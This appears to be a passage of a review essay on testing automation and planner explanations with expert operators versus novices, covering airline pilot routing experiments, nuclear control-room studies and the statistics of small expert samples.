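The tool showed storms, winds and routes on a map, with current weather and a one-hour forecast. It also calculated fuel and arrival times. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version:

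- With *sketching*, pilots drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The computer filled in details such as the best altitudes.
- With *requests*, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- With *automatic suggestions*, they had both of these functions, and the computer had already proposed a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

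All the pilots then worked on the same four cases, each involving an aircraft that had already taken off and had bad weather ahead. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made a particular choice.

| Case | Choice | Sketching | Requests | Automatic suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Portland to the Chicago area | The computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | A northern route, with better winds | 6 | 9 | 10 |
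| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | The computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | A northern route, slightly shorter | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the first case, everyone went north of the storm, but six of the ten pilots who sketched stayed further from it than the computer's route did. They had to choose each leg themselves, and at one point they could either continue past the storm or start turning towards their destination. To decide, they zoomed in on the map and saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm, which led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the computer's finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed clear of the weather.

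All the routes the pilots chose in that case were reasonable, so the computer's suggestion did no harm. But it affected how much they explored. Four of the ten pilots who sketched worked out routes on both sides of the storm, compared with none of the other 20.

The second case shows that pilots can choose worse routes without a suggestion. The storm looked smaller to the south, and four of the ten pilots who sketched a route went that way, into a headwind. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the wind map.

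The researchers designed the third case so that the planner would suggest a poor route. It treated the forecast as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe storms that might grow together. A route to the west was safer but passed through some turbulence near the end. A pilot would know that summer storms in Texas are unpredictable, so this case tested whether professionals would use their own knowledge to overrule the planner.

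Four of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions chose the poor route, but not blindly. Nine of the ten in that group worked out routes on both sides of the weather, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them created the western route but rejected it solely because of turbulence, then went back to the computer's route without asking whether the storms around it might develop differently. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

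A pilot who had only the sketching tool chose the same poor route without any suggestion. He planned each leg by looking at the nearest storm and never compared complete routes. Afterwards he said the western route was clearly better. So making people do more of the planning doesn't guarantee a good plan. Another pilot in the sketching group flew all the way around the eastern side of the storms, using 24% more fuel than the western route.

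Layton and colleagues emphasise that a design could "induce 40% of the pilots studied to select a poor flight plan". This is too strong, because one pilot in ten chose that plan with no suggestion, and the paper reports no significance test for these choices. A chi-square test, which the researchers used for the other cases, gives a p-value of about 0.30 for the three groups, in which 1, 3 and 4 out of 10 pilots chose the poor plan. The differences in the first case are much less likely to be due to chance, so the experiment provides good evidence that suggestions change which plans pilots consider and choose, but weaker evidence that they lead pilots to choose bad ones.

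The experiment also did not test an explanation, although the researchers told the pilots that the planner had chosen the automatic route by requiring no turbulence and no precipitation. This was an accurate reason for the plan, but it omitted the planner's main weakness, that it did not allow for forecast errors. A line such as "this route passes between two storms that may merge" might have helped more, though no group saw one.

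The fourth case had no clearly correct answer. The northern route saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting toward it, and a third of the pilots preferred the southern route as a precaution. Like infantry commanders, competent pilots can reasonably disagree about a plan. An experimenter who marked either route as wrong would have mistaken a preference for a lack of understanding.

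Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. With ten people in each group, only a strong relationship would have been visible. All the pilots were also highly experienced, so the finding doesn't show how they would have compared with beginners.

The researchers recommend that the computer propose the best route on each side of a storm and leave the choice to the pilot. They expect this to make people look at the same critical information as sketching did, but warn that people might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. The experiment with German helicopter pilots later gave the idea some support, since pilots who saw every workable solution kept better track of their drones than those who received a single proposal.

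### The same tool for airline dispatchers

Pilots share this kind of planning with the airline's dispatchers on the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a companion report, describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. Smith (1997) draws on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and concludes that a suggestion made early in a person's own work on a problem can affect how they assess the situation and compare solutions. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

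Smith's conclusion covers both pilots, who have to fly through whatever weather is on the route, and dispatchers, who do not. If an early suggestion influenced only one group, the cause might lie in that group's training or circumstances. Since the conclusion covers both, a more general cause seems likelier, such as the effort of building a second plan once a complete one is on the screen.

Smith argues more broadly that having an expert make the final decision, the usual safeguard against a planner's mistakes, depends on the expert's judgement being independent of the planner's. It is no longer independent if the planner presents its answer before the expert has looked at the problem. An explanation attached to the answer would arrive just as early, so it could add to the planner's influence unless it also gave the expert a reason to doubt the plan.

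### Nuclear operating crews

Some of the most realistic tests of transparency with licensed professionals come from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant.

The first two experiments dealt with automation of individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that prevent unsafe combinations of actions. Displays that made this automation visible appeared to improve the crews' performance. In the third experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures by itself and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not recur. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be careful about assuming that transparency will help when automation acts as an agent.

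The third experiment is the closest of the three to planning. An operating procedure is an ordered series of actions towards a goal, much like a plan, although people wrote it in advance. The crews may have gained little from the display because they already knew the procedures, just as the fast Minecraft builders may already have understood their teammate. The display may also have been less well designed than those in the first two experiments. The experiments can't separate these explanations because they had no novice group and used a different display for each type of automation.

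All three experiments used licensed crews in the same kind of simulator, yet the results differed, so they do not support a general claim that experts benefit from transparency. What the automation does, and what the display adds to the operator's existing knowledge, could matter as much as the operator's licence.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a later report for the US Department of Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed the evidence for the transparency levels used in the military experiments and found it unconvincing. Task performance improved in some studies but did not always follow the levels as predicted, and the effects on workload were mostly weak. They also point out that the increase in trust found by Mercado and colleagues was limited to certain blocks of the data.

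Researchers have built the levels differently. Skraaning and colleagues found that information belonging to one level sometimes appeared at another, even within a single interface. Two studies described as comparing "reasoning" with "reasoning and predictions" may therefore have tested different things. This makes it harder to attribute a difference between students and professionals to expertise when the studies also used different displays.

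The same report discusses the opposite approach, in which automation runs invisibly so that operators can concentrate on other work. Boeing deliberately did this with MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the 737 MAX 8, and the report treats the aircraft's two fatal accidents as a failure of transparency design. Pilots can't apply their knowledge of flying to a function they don't know is acting. So even if the Army aviators did better with less on their screens, that doesn't justify hiding automation from them altogether.

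### Knowing the work, the algorithm or the tool

In these studies, "expert" can refer to domain expertise, planner expertise, or tool expertise, which comes from practice with a particular interface. A person can have any one of these without the others.

| Participants | Know the work | Know how the software decides | Practised with the interface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast Minecraft builders | Yes | No | No |
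| Quizbowl enthusiasts | Yes | Probably not | Partly, since it resembled a site many of them used |
| Airline pilots | Yes | Probably not | About 90 minutes of training |
| Planning researchers | No | Yes | No |
| Returning crowdworkers | No | No | One or two earlier sessions |

An operator who has worked with the same planner for a year has the first and third kinds, and probably some of the second. None of the groups in the table has this combination. The pilots come closest on knowledge of the work, but 90 minutes is too short to learn when a planner tends to go wrong.

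The planning researchers who took part in the small test in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* were six colleagues from the same research group at Saarland University. They already understood the theory behind the explanations but had never used the tool or seen the problem, in which two trucks with limited fuel had to deliver five packages. The problem had 11 plan properties, such as using the same truck for two packages, and 10 minimal conflicts between them. Each property had a value between 1 and 3.

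Three of the researchers could ask why a plan lacked some property, and the other three could not. All three with explanations reached a score of 9, after about six attempts on average. Of the three without explanations, one gave up after five attempts, and the other two used all ten and had an average score of 8.5. Including the person who gave up, the group's average score was 7.3. The explanations seem to have saved some effort, but the size of the benefit depends mainly on how one counts the person who gave up.

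The paper gives 14 as the highest possible score, which would mean that three planning researchers with explanations all scored well below it. More likely, 14 is the total value of all 11 properties. The listed conflicts prevent any plan from satisfying more than 7 of them, so no plan could score 14, and 9 may have been the best achievable score.

The researchers who received explanations rated their helpfulness at an average of 3.66 out of 5. This is proportionally lower than the crowdworkers' later average of 6 out of 7, even though the researchers were colleagues of the designers. They may have been harder to impress because they already knew how such explanations work. Only three researchers answered, so the difference could also be due to chance.

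The six participants' comments were more informative than their scores. Almost all of them began by choosing a combination of properties that no plan could satisfy, and most complained that they could not ask why it was impossible. The version for crowdworkers two years later included that question. The six participants also wanted to ask about up to three properties at once and found long answers badly arranged. One wanted the answers to leave out properties that a plan satisfied only by chance.

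People with planner expertise are good at finding such gaps because they know what the software could compute, but they may be poor at predicting what operators will find confusing. Neither these researchers nor the testers of the Mars Express planner could have said whether a plan made sense for a real delivery company or spacecraft. If the "expert participants" in a study are planning researchers, the study has tested whether the explanation is clear to people who know how planners work, not whether it helps anyone judge a plan in their own field.

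Tool expertise is the hardest of the three to study in a laboratory because it takes so long to develop. Records of everyday use of software agents could help, since a company can count how often each user approves an action or interrupts the agent over months. But these counts don't measure users' understanding. If experienced users approve more actions without checking, they may have learned which ones are safe, or they may have stopped reading them. If they interrupt more often, they may be better at spotting mistakes or may be giving the agent harder work.

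To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to measure whether each decision was right, for example by planting errors in a few of the agent's plans. They could also borrow the method from the first Minecraft study and occasionally ask users to predict what the agent will do next. Approval records alone would not distinguish a user who approves everything and predicts well from one who approves everything with no idea what the agent will do.

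### Which way expertise moved the results

Across the studies so far, expertise has gone with larger, smaller and reversed effects, and sometimes with no visible difference.

| With more expertise | Where it happened | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger benefit | Quizbowl experts gained more from combining highlights and evidence; people with a computer science background gained more from pictures in the package-delivery study | Experts and novices played Quizbowl under different conditions; the package-delivery subgroups were small |
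| Smaller benefit | All the computer's help together affected Quizbowl experts less | It mixed explanations with answers |
| Reversed | Explanations slowed fast Minecraft builders, while a short phrase helped slow ones | The slowdown is only weakly supported |
| No visible difference | Professionals and novices both missed more rare targets in image searches | Concerns rare targets, not explanations |

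Much of this variation may come from how much the explanation adds to what a person already knows. A short phrase about the cobot's current activity gave a slow builder new information but was probably obvious to a fast one. A passage about Thoreau was more useful to a Quizbowl expert, who knew the subject well enough to judge whether it supported the computer's answer. By this reasoning, an operator should gain least from explanations that restate how the work is normally done and most from those that give information available only from the planner, such as a conflict between two distant parts of a schedule.

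This is a guess from a few dissimilar experiments, and it ignores the attention needed to read an explanation. The fast builders did worse with more information, even though all of it was accurate. An operator with several other duties might also do worse after reading new, accurate information if it arrives at the wrong moment.

These studies offer the least evidence on the situation that matters most for oversight, where the planner is sometimes wrong. The pilot study included a poor suggestion but no novices. The Minecraft study had both experts and novices, but its cobot was always cooperative. Only the Quizbowl experiment had both groups work with the same fallible computer and its explanations. The experts were better at dismissing the computer's mistakes, but they also dismissed some of its correct answers.

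## What small expert samples can show, and designs that combine both groups

Testing operators directly avoids the need to guess whether novices resemble them. But expert studies usually have far fewer participants and often no comparison group, so they need at least as much checking as crowdworker studies.

### Six successes, two groups of 50 and eight people

Suppose six operators each look for a fault in a plan with the help of explanations, and all six find it. (The JPL study of a Neptune mission also had six participants, though it reported no success rate.) A perfect score in the sample doesn't mean that all operators would succeed. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval when everyone succeeds:

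lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

If all six operators in a study succeed, the lower limit of the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 54%. An explanation that does not work for almost half of all operators could therefore still produce six successes out of six.

| Operators, all successful | Lower end of the interval |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 29% |
| 6 | 54% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 36 | 90% |

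Exact intervals are somewhat wide, as Thulin points out. The Wilson interval, a common approximation, has a lower limit of 61% for six out of six, which hardly changes the conclusion. The result also needs a comparison, because if 80% of operators would find the fault without any explanation, a useless explanation would still produce six out of six about 26% of the time.

Crowdworker studies have limits of their own. Researchers usually call a difference reliably detectable if they would have an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance threshold. For two groups of n people:

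smallest reliably detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / n)

With 50 people per group, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is about 0.56 standard deviations. A difference that large would put the average person in the better group ahead of about 71% of the other group. The groups in the robot navigation study and the three plan-property domains were about this size. Studies of this size often miss smaller benefits. Lakens's *Sample Size Justification* gives them a 70% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations.

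The crowdworkers' Mars rover result is therefore only weak evidence that explanations had no lasting benefit. Fouilhé and colleagues had groups of 65 and 66 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.49 standard deviations, or roughly 2 points out of 27. If the language model had raised scores by one point, they would have had about a one in four chance of detecting it.

Now suppose eight people each use both interfaces. The relevant standard deviation is how much the gain from the new interface varies from person to person. The smallest average gain the study is likely to detect is roughly 2.8 / √8, or about 1.0 standard deviations. Eight people give only a poor estimate of that variation, and allowing for this raises the figure to about 1.2. With an average gain that large, about 88% of operators would do better with the new interface. The IMPACT evaluation had eight participants,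 so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Using each person twice is still the efficient choice when experts are scarce. Lakens gives the saving as:

people needed = people needed in two separate groups × (1 − r) / 2

Here r is the correlation between a person's scores with the two interfaces. If r is 0.5, 25 operators who use both can replace 100 people split into two groups. The drawback is that learning carries over. An operator who has read why the planner avoids noon will still know the reason after the explanations are removed. Researchers can reduce this problem by using new plans and varying the order of the interfaces.

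### Problems that more participants would not solve

People from the team that built a tool, such as two of the JPL study's participants, know what every screen is meant to show, so they are unlikely to reveal that a label is confusing. They may also want the tool to succeed. If two of the six successful operators in the example had been on the development team, four independent successes would remain, and the lower limit would fall from 54% to 40%.

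When a facilitator operates the prototype, participants can't get lost in the software, press the wrong button or make a plan that the prepared screens don't cover. Researchers learn what participants want to see, but they can't meaningfully time the work or count mistakes. The facilitator also knows which screen comes next and may give hints without meaning to.

Without a control condition, researchers can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effects of the operators' experience or an easy plan. A shortage of experts only partly excuses leaving out the control, because each operator can work both with and without the explanation. The experiment with Army aviators compared its displays this way.

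Many small studies also rely on opinions. *Explainability Assistant* (2026), a recent example from outside planning, had three experts use two tools that explain models of energy consumption. Each expert answered five questions with a conventional dashboard and five with a conversational interface. They got 93% right with the dashboard and 100% with the conversational interface, a difference of one answer out of 15. The paper acknowledges that this isn't statistically significant, but still suggests that the conversational tool "maintains or improves objective performance". All three experts also rated that tool at or near the maximum for ease of use and said they would use it again, but that doesn't mean they would make better decisions with it.

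Selective publication distorts the evidence most when studies are small. If eight people each use both interfaces, the measured benefit must be at least about 0.84 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the real benefit is 0.4, only about one study in six will reach that threshold, and those that do will report at least twice the real benefit. If journals publish only those studies, readers will see consistent but badly inflated results.

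Trials without a statistical test are even easier to report selectively, since the team that built the tool often decides whether the operators' reactions are worth writing up. It is hard to know how many disappointing trials went unreported. Descriptions of a study can also become more favourable outside the original paper. A JPL poster about the Neptune project refers to a "detailed user study", while the paper describes a "light-weight simulation".

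### Where a few experts are enough

Small studies are much better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are. If a problem affects a share p of operators, the chance that at least one of n participants has it is:

chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A study with six operators has a 91% chance of revealing a problem that affects one operator in three, but only a 26% chance if the problem affects one in twenty. A single clear case is enough to prove that the problem exists, even without a control group.

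Experts are particularly good at noticing missing information because they know what they would normally check. The Neptune participants' suggestions led the researchers to plan displays of past outcomes and long-term forecasts. Experts also know how teams currently do the work. When a new observation made an existing one less likely, the Neptune participants discussed ways to compromise without using the spacecraft's autonomy. A crowdworker could hardly have suggested this, knowing only the procedure in the instructions.

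A varied group will usually find more problems than a uniform one. Lakens similarly notes that choosing interviewees who are likely to say something new is more efficient than choosing them at random. A scientist, an engineer and a mission planner will probably raise more distinct objections than three mission planners, but researchers can't use their answers to estimate what most operators think.

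### Carrying an effect over to operators

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the term *transportability* for a licence to apply causal effects found in experiments to a new population. They complain that researchers usually list "threats", reasons why a result might not carry over, and rarely state the assumptions under which it would. "Our participants were crowdworkers" is a threat. An assumption that would justify carrying the result over is that people with the same experience benefit equally, whether or not they are operators. If so:

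effect among operators = Σ (effect at each level of experience × share of operators at that level)

Take a study of 400 people, half of whom had explanations. The effect is the increase in the share of correct judgements.

| Experience in the work | Effect | Share of participants | Share of operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 points | 80% | 0% |
| Up to 5 years | 10 points | 15% | 30% |
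| Over 5 years | 2 points | 5% | 70% |

The average effect in the study is 17.6 points. Among operators, it is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points, a quarter of that.

The new figure depends mostly on the 20 participants with over five years of experience. If each person judged one plan and about 70% of the judgements were correct, the 95% margin around 4.4 would be roughly 29 points either way. Reweighting makes the estimate relevant to operators, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few experienced participants.

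If nobody in the study had over five years of experience, the formula becomes 3 + 0.7 × e, where e is the unknown effect on the most experienced operators. If they benefit as much as people with up to five years of experience, the average effect is 10 points. If the benefit continues to fall by 10 points per level, e is zero and the average effect is 3 points. If explanations distract them and cause a 5-point loss, the average effect is slightly negative. Recruiting another thousand novices wouldn't show which of these is right.

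According to *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* (2019), when a study could not have included part of the target population, researchers can extrapolate with a model or restrict their claim to the people the study could have included. In the example, the restricted claim would cover only 30% of operators.

Years of experience may also be the wrong thing to measure. According to *Variable selection for transportability* (2019), researchers have to account for characteristics that both change the effect and differ between the populations. Expertise in the domain, the planner and the tool could each be such a characteristic. With three levels of each, there would be 27 combinations, and a study of 100 people would average fewer than four people per combination.

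*Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019) also assumes that taking part does not itself affect the outcome. Operators who know that researchers are watching may check plans more carefully than usual. The formula also adjusts only for differences between people, so if the plan was a six-step route on a grid map, the result still concerns only routes of that kind.

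### Bringing novices closer to operators

Researchers can train novices until they reach a fixed standard, then assign them at random to work with or without explanations. An explanation is then less likely to help merely by teaching the rules. The qualification test in the robot navigation study served a similar purpose. Training to a fixed standard takes longer, and researchers must also pay people who never qualify.

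Repeated attempts make the standard easier to pass by chance. If it is nine correct judgements out of ten, a person who is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of passing on one attempt, but a 55% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Even well-trained novices won't know what the training leaves out, such as which supplier always delivers late.

Repeated sessions give participants practice with the tool, as when Eifler and colleagues invited crowdworkers back. The main drawback is dropout. If 80% of participants return each time, only 41% will reach the fifth session, so researchers who want 50 people per group at the end have to start with about 122 in each. Those who remain will have had a few hours of practice, still far less than an operator gets in a month.

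Trainees from the profession already know much of its vocabulary and procedure, and a school may be able to supply more participants than an operations team can. The West Point experiment included six cadets, but their results were not reported separately. Testing trainees alongside novices would be more informative than testing either group alone. If explanations helped trainees less than novices, researchers would have at least some data for extrapolating to operators. But they would need to work around the school's timetable, and most trainees have not yet been held responsible for a failed plan.

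### Running one protocol with both groups

The clearest published programme of this kind concerns nuclear control rooms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments on common control-room tasks, partly to develop a way of using novices in a field that depends on experts. After a workshop in March 2018, it ran a fourth experiment in a full-scope simulator to check the findings with formerly licensed operators. The NRC reports that the results further validated the earlier ones.

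This is encouraging for studies with novices, at least for routine control-room tasks, but judging a planner's proposal may depend more on experience. Former operators may also be out of practice, and any difference between them and the novices could have come from the simulator as well as the participants.

Published explanation studies that include both groups are less systematic. The Quizbowl experiment gave both groups the same computer help but different incentives. *Attention Flows* (2020) had three language researchers and seven Prolific participants with a self-reported computer science education try a tool for comparing language models. Both groups explored it freely and gave feedback, so the study has no common test score for comparing them.

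A small expert group also limits what the comparison can detect. Suppose 200 crowdworkers and 20 operators take part, and half of each group gets explanations. The study could reliably detect a difference in how much explanations helped the two groups only if that difference was at least about 1.3 standard deviations. Adding thousands of crowdworkers would lower this threshold only to about 1.25. If everyone worked both with and without explanations, and scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.7.

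The study could then detect that an explanation helps novices a lot and harms operators, but probably not that it helps operators half as much as it helps novices. The operators account for most of the cost. The task is also a compromise, because it has to be simple enough for crowdworkers to learn and hard enough for operators to need help.

### Simulators and records of real work

Realistic simulators include the workload and interruptions that online studies lack. Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed crews in such a simulator, but no experiment of this kind seems to have combined plan explanations with rare planner errors. If 5 in 1,000 plans were bad, most sessions would contain no bad plans.

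One compromise is to plant a single bad plan late in a long session of good ones. Only the first error is a fair test, because operators who find it will start looking for others, so each operator yields only one observation. If 14 of 20 operators caught the error, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 46% to 88%. The study would take a lot of professional time to produce an imprecise estimate, and operators in a simulator may still expect something to go wrong.

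Records of real operations avoid that expectation. An employer could switch explanations on or off at random for each plan, then log whether operators opened them, how long they took and what they decided. The study of gig drivers followed people through real work, but much of its evidence came from daily surveys.

Suppose operators judge 10,000 plans in a year, half with explanations and half without, and each condition includes 25 bad plans. If explanations raised detection of bad plans from 60% to 80%, the employer would have only about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference. But each condition would also include almost 5,000 good plans, enough to detect a fall in needless rejections from 10% to 8% if the results didn't vary too much between operators.

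Logging takes little effort once the software is in place, but it is hard to find out which decisions were right, because a rejected plan never runs and an accepted one may succeed by luck. Independent specialists would have to review a sample of plans without knowing what the operators decided. Employers may also refuse to switch off an explanation that they believe prevents accidents, or to plant a bad plan in a live system unless a later check is certain to stop it.
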